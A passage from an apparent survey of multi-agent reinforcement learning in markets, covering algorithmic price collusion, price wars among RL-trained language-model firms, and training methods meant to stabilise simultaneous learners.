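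The learners nevertheless settled above the Nash price. The profit-based collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN over the last tenth of training. Both methods moved to competitive prices while exploration was high. As exploration faded, the two firms' prices rose together.

In another experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO on many parallel episodes, which made it harder for each firm to adapt to its rival's particular strategy, and prices stayed at the competitive level. The high prices in the main experiment therefore depended on each firm facing a fairly predictable rival.

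Friedrich and colleagues treated a pair of firms as converged if the average gap between their prices was below a fifth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices, or about 0.046. Two firms whose prices rose and fell together would pass this test, and prices did keep moving within each episode even after training. The DQN firms raised their prices gradually and cut them near the end, while the PPO firms started high and slowly undercut each other.

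When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN firm to cut its price early in an episode, the firm neither gained nor lost money from the cut over the episode, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent. They did not search for the most profitable response to the rival's policy, so a different response might have been profitable. The firms also cut prices near the end of each episode, when there was little time left to punish them, which shows that they had learned part of the theoretical argument.

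Lower learning rates made the two firms' prices more similar and more competitive. This fits the earlier result that smaller steps help gradient learners settle. Higher rates did not reliably increase collusion, because a firm that adapts quickly also overreacts to its rival's random actions.

A larger replay buffer made DQN more collusive and widened the gap between the firms' prices. Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN resisted collusion in their own study because it learns from random draws of past experience. The buffer result casts some doubt on that explanation because it shows that storing more experience does not always make prices more competitive, but neither study isolates the effect of the random draws.

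Information about the rival's stock had little effect. When the firms could not see it, PPO's index fell from 0.43 to 0.41 and DQN's from 0.23 to 0.21. Hiding the current round number lowered the indices to 0.36 and 0.19.

### Markets with more than two firms

Most of these experiments have only two firms, so they may overstate how high prices settle in larger markets. When Frick added a third firm, the average profit index fell from about 0.30 to 0.25, and the share of unprofitable deviations fell from 36 to 30 per cent. With four firms, profits were lower still, and punishments deterred a sizeable share of deviations only after about 100,000 rounds.

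Friedrich and colleagues cite experiments by Hettich, who used DQN, and by Abada and Lambin as evidence that collusion weakens with more than two firms. The number of strategy combinations grows exponentially with the number of firms, so the firms are less likely to find a collusive one together. The resulting lower prices are not necessarily steadier, since adding firms made best-response play less stable in the Cournot markets discussed earlier.

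Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*, trained eight agents at the same time to act as electricity producers. The producers, five in Germany and three in Austria, sold reserve power, which grid operators use to correct imbalances between supply and demand. Together they could supply about twice the required amount. The market operator accepted the cheapest bids it could use and paid each producer the price it had bid.

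Using market data from January to August 2024, Morri and colleagues measured each producer's average reward over each full pass through the data. All eight rewards rose, then levelled off. The researchers call the result stationary and stress that it may not be an equilibrium. They did not test whether any producer could gain by changing its bids.

Profits were very unequal, and a few producers could push others' profits almost to zero. A producer left with almost no profit may have had no better bid available, or may have failed to find one. Its reward could level off in either case.

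This market also differs from one with independent learners and elastic demand, because each producer's critic received the bids of the other producers in its country during training, and the operator needed a fixed quantity whatever the price. The experiment shows that eight learners can reach steady rewards under those conditions.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested steady outcomes more thoroughly. They trained four generators in 18 versions of an electricity market, again with fixed demand and critics that could use information about the whole market, and measured the results after exploration had ended. They then chose three versions for closer study, partly because prices there were stable and a firm could still gain in the short run by changing its bid. The closer tests therefore cannot show how often such learners settle.

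In two of the three versions, rivals lowered their bids after a forced deviation and later raised them again, as expected under collusion. In the third, they did not punish the deviation, and the researchers attribute the high prices to limits on the transmission network.

The researchers also retrained the firms with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. Punishment disappeared in the two markets that had shown it, but bids did not fall consistently, so even in those markets high prices seem to have depended partly on the network. The firms with little memory also settled more smoothly, which suggests that firms reacting to each other had caused some of the earlier movement.

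### Prices that keep moving

Some learners end in a repeating price cycle, an outcome between steady prices and collapse. In the well-known Edgeworth cycle, firms undercut each other in turn until one returns to a high price and the others follow. Friedrich and colleagues cite Klein's Q-learners, which took turns setting prices, as an example. Average prices in such a cycle can be well above the Nash level, although no single price lasts. In Frick's experiment, about half of the pairs alternated between two price levels after a forced deviation, but the swings were small and died away.

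Simple copying can also keep prices moving. Suppose that two firms in the logit market each charge their rival's last price. Both start at 2, and one cuts its price to 1.8 for a single round. In the next round, the rival charges 1.8 and the first firm returns to 2, and they keep swapping prices every round after that. The firm charging 1.8 earns about 0.421 and the one charging 2 earns 0.237, compared with 0.333 each when both charge 2. Their average profit barely falls, and the firm that made the initial cut is the first to earn the higher profit.

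Tran and Yu saw this pattern among language models they had trained with reinforcement learning. They worked mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that read a description of the market and replied with a price. Their training method, GRPO, runs similar sessions in groups of eight and raises the probability of choices that earned more than the group's average.

In self-play, where both firms were copies of the model in training, prices settled near the Nash level within 50 rounds of updates. The untrained model had charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13 per cent of the Nash profit. But the trained model had learned a fixed rule, to charge 0.5 above cost whatever its rival did. This suited the training market, where the equilibrium margin was 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the model still added only 0.5 to the cost and charged about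 10.5 instead of 14.73.

### Price wars after training

Tran and Yu also trained the model nine times against a scripted rival that normally charged the monopoly price but undercut it in about half of the rounds. They then stopped training and let two copies of each model compete. In seven cases, the copies kept prices well above the Nash level, usually at about 2. A forced price cut of 10 per cent lost money in four of those seven. In the other two cases, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

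The worst price war came from a different version of the training. The model rarely tried very low prices by itself, so in two training runs Tran and Yu replaced 3 per cent of its responses to undercutting with a deliberate price war and trained it on the results. Copies of the model from one run fell into a price war at or below cost in all 40 test sessions, and the price reached zero in 38. Copies from the other run settled at a price of 2 in all 40.

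A pricing habit that does little harm in training can cause losses later. Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model, trained in 16-round episodes against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to charge a few cents less than the rival's last price each round. Prices fell slowly, so the habit reduced profit only slightly within an episode. But if two copies each charge 2 cents less than the other's last price, they go from the monopoly price of 1.925 to the unit cost of 1 in 47 rounds. In 100-round tests, the version trained to value later profits ended with an average price of about 0.85, which is below unit cost.

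All these price wars broke out after learning had stopped, when fixed policies met an opponent unlike the one in training. Neither firm was changing the other's learning problem, so this is weak evidence that simultaneous learning causes price wars, especially since the models that did learn together settled near the Nash price. It is better evidence that a firm should test a pricing model against unfamiliar rivals, and for longer than a training episode, before using it.

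The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect whether prices settle:

| Study | Learner | Firms | Demand | Information about the market | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-table | 2 | Logit, elastic for each firm | Both firms' last prices | Fixed policies, high prices and punishment |
| Deng and colleagues | PPO, DQN | 2 | Logit, or all buyers choose the cheaper firm | Both firms' last prices | Mostly near equilibrium; more varied prices when the cheaper firm takes all buyers |
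| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 2 to 4 | Logit | All firms' last prices | Steady high prices with two firms; 36% of tested deviations unprofitable |
| Friedrich and colleagues | PPO, DQN | 2 | Logit, limited stock | Last prices, stocks and round number | Moderately high prices that move within each episode |
| Morri and colleagues | Actor-critic, with critics that see bids in the same country | 8 | Fixed quantity | Own information when bidding | Level rewards; no test of best responses |
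| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | Actor-critic, with critics that see market-wide information | 4 | Fixed quantity | Own results and all local prices | Punishment in two of three selected markets |
| Tran and Yu | Language model trained in self-play | 2 | Logit | Past prices | Near the Nash price, using a fixed margin |
| Tran and Yu | Language model trained against a scripted rival, then paired with a copy | 2 | Logit | Past prices | High prices in seven of nine cases, price wars in two |

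## Training methods meant to keep learning stable

Besides the centralised critics, staged curricula and proportional-response rule described earlier, researchers have proposed several ways to make simultaneous learners settle more reliably. Most change when each agent learns, how fast it learns or which opponents it learns against.

### Taking turns

When both coffee firms use a step size of 0.45 and update at once, their prices move apart. Suppose instead that the first firm updates its price and the second waits until it has done so. Let x_1 and x_2 again be the distances of the two prices from the Nash price of 4. The first firm's error becomes −0.8·x_1 + 0.45·x_2, exactly as before. The second firm then applies the same rule to the first firm's new error instead of its old one. Each round multiplies the pair of errors by one of these matrices:

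```
Simultaneous             Alternating
[ −0.8     0.45 ]        [ −0.8     0.45   ]
[  0.45   −0.8  ]        [ −0.36   −0.5975 ]
```

A matrix's eigenvalues determine whether multiplying by it repeatedly makes the errors grow or shrink. For simultaneous updates, the eigenvalues are −0.35 and −1.25, so part of the error grows by 25% every round. For alternating updates, they are two complex numbers of size 0.8, so the errors swing back and forth but shrink by an average of 20% per round. If the firms start with prices of 4.1 and 3.9, the first round of alternating updates takes them to 3.875 and 4.024, and after ten rounds both prices are within 0.02 of 4. With simultaneous updates, the gap between the prices grows from 0.2 to about 1.86 over the same ten rounds.

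Taking turns raises the step-size limit from 0.4 to 0.5, the same as for a lone learner. This removes the instability that the second learner adds, but a firm will still overshoot if its steps are too large even against a fixed rival.

Turn-taking works here because the slopes that the two firms follow are both slopes of a single function:

12(p_1 + p_2) − 2p_1² − 2p_2² + p_1·p_2

This function is greatest when both prices are 4. An update by one firm alone always raises it if the step size is below 0.5, but simultaneous updates by both firms can lower it. A game with such a shared function is called a potential game.

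*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument for teams with a shared reward. If the agents take turns switching to their best responses, the reward never falls, so it must eventually level off. In the paper's example, three agents each estimate an unknown number from noisy data, and the team uses the average of their estimates. Switching simultaneously multiplies the largest part of the error by 4/3 each round, while taking turns multiplies it by about 0.54 per full pass.

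Most competitive games have no shared function, and turn-taking can then fail. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, best responses cycle even if the players take turns.

Less abrupt learning rules can still benefit from updating in turns in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study learners that favour the actions that would have most improved their past results. In one game they give, such an algorithm reaches a Nash equilibrium with alternating updates but stays away from equilibrium with simultaneous ones, from the same starting point. Poker programs, including Libratus, have long used alternating updates. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) show that turns can also speed up gradient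 learners in zero-sum games. After 100 times as many steps, the error in the learners' average strategies is about 100 times smaller with turns, but apparently only about 10 times smaller without them.

The main drawback of turn-taking is that it is slow, because only one agent learns at a time. Morri and colleagues compared it, with agents making best responses in turn, against two other methods in their German and Austrian reserve-power market, which has a form of potential function. Turn-taking was the slowest of the three. Deep reinforcement learning was the fastest, but it needed training beforehand.

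Taking turns to learn is different from taking turns to set prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou cite work in which Q-learners that took turns setting prices reached either collusive equilibria or price cycles above the competitive level.

### Learning at different speeds

A compromise is to let all the agents learn at once but at different rates, so that the slow ones change little while the fast one adapts. In the coffee market, a firm can keep its step size of 0.45 and the two firms will still converge, as long as its rival's step size is below 0.32. If the rival uses 0.045, the errors shrink to about 0.83 times their previous size each round. But the firms would also converge if both used a step size just under 0.4, so unequal rates are not necessary in this market.

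Nekoei and colleagues tested the idea on 12 cooperative tasks, including robot warehouses and StarCraft battles. One agent learned at a different rate from the others, and the agents swapped roles at intervals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for PPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for deep Q-learning. The new method had more settings to tune, which may explain part of the gain. When the researchers limited both Q-learning methods to 50 trial settings, the one with unequal speeds did better in seven of ten tasks. The researchers did not test competing agents.

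*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives the main theoretical result for competing agents. It covers two players in a zero-sum game with several states, each learning by a policy gradient method. Each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other's actions. If one player learns much more slowly than the other, the slower player's policies come close on average to a Nash equilibrium within a bounded number of episodes.

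For an error of ε, the two players' learning rates are proportional to ε^10.5 and ε^6, so their ratio is ε^4.5. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 requires one player to learn about 30,000 times more slowly than the other. The guarantee applies only to the average quality of the slow player's policies, not to its final policy. The players must also agree in advance which of them will be slow.

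The proof relies on the game being zero-sum. The fast player stays close to its best response, so the slow player is in effect trying to limit the harm that response can do. In a zero-sum game, the slow player can find the right direction by following its own slope as if the opponent's policy were fixed. This doesn't work in a market, because a firm's profit also depends on how its rival's response changes. A coffee firm that follows its own slope against a fast rival ends at 4, whereas taking the rival's response into account would lead it to 4.21. The coffee firms still converge, but learners in other games may not. Daskalakis and colleagues cite work by Mazumdar and others in which independent policy gradient learners fail to converge in games that are not zero-sum, even when they start close to equilibrium.

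*Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the approach to Q-learning that approximates values instead of storing them in a table, but it too is limited to zero-sum games.

Real firms may also each want to keep learning for longer than their rival. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, trained pairs of Q-learners in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues and varied how quickly one of them stopped exploring. The firm that explored for longer earned more, because it could exploit a rival that had already stopped. Differences in how long the firms explored also made it hard for both to earn more than the Nash profit. By contrast, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion, so the effect on prices remains uncertain.

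### Limits on how fast policies may change

Researchers can limit how far every agent's policy moves instead of slowing down one agent. PPO already does this for each agent separately, but small changes compound across agents. If ten agents each make their chosen action 10 per cent more likely, the combination of those actions becomes about 2.6 times as likely. With two agents, it would become only 21 per cent more likely. To keep the increase to 21 per cent with ten agents, each could make its action only about 2 per cent more likely. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and Beck, 2022) proves that a suitable limit on all agents' policies guarantees steady improvement, and that the limit for each agent should depend on the number of agents. The proof is for cooperative agents and does not cover competing firms, which have no shared reward that could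 improve steadily.

*Bring Your Own Objective* (Narang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies limits of this kind to DMart, a simulated market for datacentre bandwidth. Programs with data to send bid for network links in new auctions about every 10 microseconds. The highest bidders may send, and they pay the highest losing bid. The market may oscillate if every program adjusts its bids to recent prices, because those bids set the next prices.

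DMart has two main safeguards. The programs revise their bidding policies much less often than the auctions take place, so each revision rests on many auctions. The rules also limit how strongly bids may respond to prices:

change in bids ≤ L_F × change in prices

The auctions turn bids back into prices, and the researchers assume a similar limit for that step:

change in prices ≤ L_H × change in bids

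If L_F × L_H is less than 1, the difference between current and stable prices shrinks with every revision. For example, if L_F is 0.8 and L_H is 0.9, each revision leaves 72 per cent of the difference, and five revisions leave 19 per cent.

In simulations, average prices settled within about four to six revisions, both when the market started from nothing and when the load on the network doubled from 40 to 80 per cent. Smoothing the price information reduced the initial overshoot.

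Narang and colleagues do not prove that L_F × L_H is below 1, and they say they offer no formal guarantee for all workloads. They assume that each data transfer is short and that new ones keep arriving, so the effects of any one transfer soon fade. They also assume that bidders cooperate. The bidding programs calculate their bids from past prices and do not use deep reinforcement learning. The reported stability tests compare smoothed with unsmoothed prices but include no run without the limits, so it is unclear how much the limits contribute. The results may not apply to a market with two firms, where each has a large effect on the price.

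A cap on how far a firm's price may move is also different from a limit on how strongly the firm responds, because the cap can make price swings smaller without removing the instability. Suppose the coffee firms keep their step size of 0.45 but may change their prices by at most 0.1 per round. If their errors are equal and opposite, the gap between their prices never grows beyond about 0.11, but the prices keep swinging. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) restricts changes in bids to avoid unrealistic fluctuations, so smooth bids in that simulation are weak evidence that the generators learned stable policies.

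### Learning how a rival behaves

Another approach is to help a firm notice that its rival has changed and respond quickly. Grondin and colleagues trained a deep Q-learner whose input included the last ten rounds of prices and which entered a market with an already trained Q-table firm. The newcomer learns which of its own prices work best after different price histories. They call this opponent modelling, although the newcomer does not explicitly forecast its rival's prices.

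The newcomer keeps two stores of experience. The larger one holds 4,000 observations from the established market, and the smaller one holds the 400 most recent observations. When the newcomer's average profit falls below a threshold, it draws more of its training data from the smaller store.

This addresses outdated data in the replay buffer. In the earlier coffee example, half of the stored rounds were outdated and the firm settled at 4.19 instead of 4. If only 10 per cent of its training data were outdated, it would settle at about 4.04.

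In the main test, the researchers temporarily forced the established firm to charge just above the Nash price. When a firm using an ordinary Q-table had faced the same change by its rival, it cut its own price too little and lost most of its sales. The new learner cut its price immediately, kept learning until its price settled at a new level, and adjusted again when the established firm returned to its old policy. But the researchers controlled when the established firm changed, and that firm did not learn from its rival, so the test does not show how two such learners would behave together.

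### Influencing how a rival learns

In opponent shaping, an agent tries to influence what its rival learns. The best-known early method, LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA agent assumes that its rival is about to take one ordinary gradient step and chooses its own policy to do well after that step.

For a coffee firm, this means adding an extra term to the slope of its profit. If the firm raises its price by 1, it expects its rival's next step to be higher by α, the learning rate it assumes for the rival. Each unit on the rival's price brings the firm one more sale, worth p_i − 1. The firm therefore follows

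12 − 4p_i + p_j + α(p_i − 1)

If both firms do this, their prices settle at (12 − α)/(3 − α). With α at 0.25, the price is about 4.27 and each firm earns 18.74 instead of 18. This is the same formula as for firms whose price experiments move together, with α in place of *A*. The step-size limit barely changes, from 0.4 to 0.42, so in this market LOLA mainly raises prices.

The price of 4.27 is not a one-round Nash equilibrium, because either firm could gain by cutting its price to about 4.07. Each firm treats its rival as a simple learner it can influence, but the rival is trying to influence it in return. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and links it to LOLA agents' failure to stay at some stable equilibria. LOLA did have an early success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other player does.

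LOLA has other limitations, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) summarises. The agent must know its opponent's learning rule, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one update ahead. Later methods address these problems in different ways:

- *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) combines LOLA with a more cautious method that has stronger convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains.
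- COLA removes the assumption that the opponent is a simple learner.
- M-FOS learns from experience how its behaviour affects opponents over many updates, so it does not need to know their learning rules.
- Advantage Alignment adds a term to PPO that takes account of other agents' gains. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it can handle more than two agents with limited information.

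Researchers usually judge these methods by whether agents learn to cooperate, which for competing firms would mean higher prices.

### Training against past opponents

An agent that always trains against its rival's latest policy may forget how to deal with earlier ones, which can keep a cycle going. One remedy is to train against a mixture of past policies. In the oldest version, fictitious play (1951), each player responds to the average of its opponents' past actions.

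Responding to the average of past outputs can stop the three Cournot firms described earlier from alternating between outputs of 2 and 4. If they start at 4, they produce 2 in the second round, which brings the average to 3. Their best response to 3 is 3, the equilibrium output, so they stay there. The four firms whose swings grew without averaging also converge.

Averaging slows learning when the latest policy was already a good guide. If both coffee firms start at 5.5, their prices fall to 4.02 after three updates when each responds to the other's latest price, but only to 4.18 when each responds to the average of the other's past prices.

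*COvolve* (2026) describes a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a collection of trained policies. The researcher plays all the policies against each other, records the payoffs and calculates a good mixture of the policies. A new policy then learns to beat that mixture and joins the collection. Suppose the collection for rock, paper, scissors contains only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins. The best mixture is now paper alone, and the best response to that is scissors, which joins next. Once the collection contains all three, the best mixture uses each a third of the time, and the process stops because no new policy can beat it.

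Averaging removes the cycle from the mixture, but the individual policies still beat each other in a circle, so a firm would have to use the whole mixture, not just the latest policy. Averaging is also clearly justified only in certain games. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that it can fail even in zero-sum games if the payoffs lack a suitable shape, as in games with several states.

The number of combinations this method has to test grows quickly as firms are added. Two firms with ten policies each have 100 combinations, while five have 100,000. But testing against even a few rivals might have revealed the behaviour that led some of Tran and Yu's language models into price wars.

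### Rewarding firms for a healthy market

In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by Karten, Crow and Jin, language models run firms in simulated marketplaces. In one scenario, The Crash, five firms sell the same product to about 30 customers a day. Each firm pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads and a 5 per cent tax on its cash. Each customer sees a random selection of firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves permanently.

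When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt within a year, as did 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4. The firms undercut each other until prices fell below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. In the same market, firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, at an average price of about $1.94.

Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost and not to follow competitors down. This helped when customers saw few firms. When customers compared all five, more than 65 per cent of firms still failed with every model, even when all five firms had these instructions. Each firm's demand is more elastic when customers compare more firms, so the result supports the claim that elastic demand can destabilise a market. However, the models were not updating their weights, so simultaneous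 reinforcement learning did not cause these failures.

The researchers next trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, with a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE++. It competed against a frozen copy of the original model. At first, all five firms followed the stabilising instructions, and fewer did so as survival improved. Over 27 rounds of training, market survival rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and prices settled near $2.00. Survival also rose for firms without the stabilising instructions, from zero to 68 per cent.

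The firms were trained to maximise more than their own profit. Karten and colleagues define a firm's basic reward as its profit, but they describe the training episodes as scored by their Economic Alignment Score, which combines profit with low bankruptcy, steady prices, market survival and a measure of fraud that matters in their other scenario. They do not give the exact formula used to train firms in The Crash. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to support a market when the reward favours this, but not that firms seeking only profit would learn to do so.

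The opponents' weights never changed during training, and the researchers say they have not tested markets in which other agents keep adapting. The study also does not calculate the Nash price, so it is unclear whether a price of $2.00 reflects a reasonable margin or mild collusion. If 30 customers divide equally among five firms, a price of about $1.33 covers the unit cost and overheads, before the tax on cash.

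### What rival firms could use

A researcher who wants to calculate an equilibrium controls every firm in the simulation. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026), for example, freezes all the other agents when it retrains one. Real competitors cannot freeze each other's software or train against each other's stored policies, and they would need an agreement to learn in turn or at different speeds.

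Such an agreement could be illegal. Grondin and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission brief, which they take to mean that existing law already covers competitors that agree on algorithm settings or use the same pretrained algorithm. A firm acting alone can still favour recent data, take smaller steps and test its software against varied opponents. An exchange or online marketplace has more options because it can set rules for everyone, as the operator of DMart does.

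Stable prices can also be bad for buyers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that some regret-minimising learners can together reach arbitrarily high prices in a logit market where customers must buy from one of two firms. In the long run, a regret-minimising learner does about as well as if it had always charged the best single price against its rival's actual prices. Low regret brings average play close to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but it does not keep prices near the Nash level in this market.

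Grondin and colleagues found that their more adaptable learner made high prices more likely and more robust. In one version, they also rewarded the newcomer for its rival's success, and the market quickly settled at a collusive price. If the coffee firms settled at their joint-monopoly price of 5.5, prices would not fluctuate, but buyers would pay 1.50 more per unit than at the Nash equilibrium.
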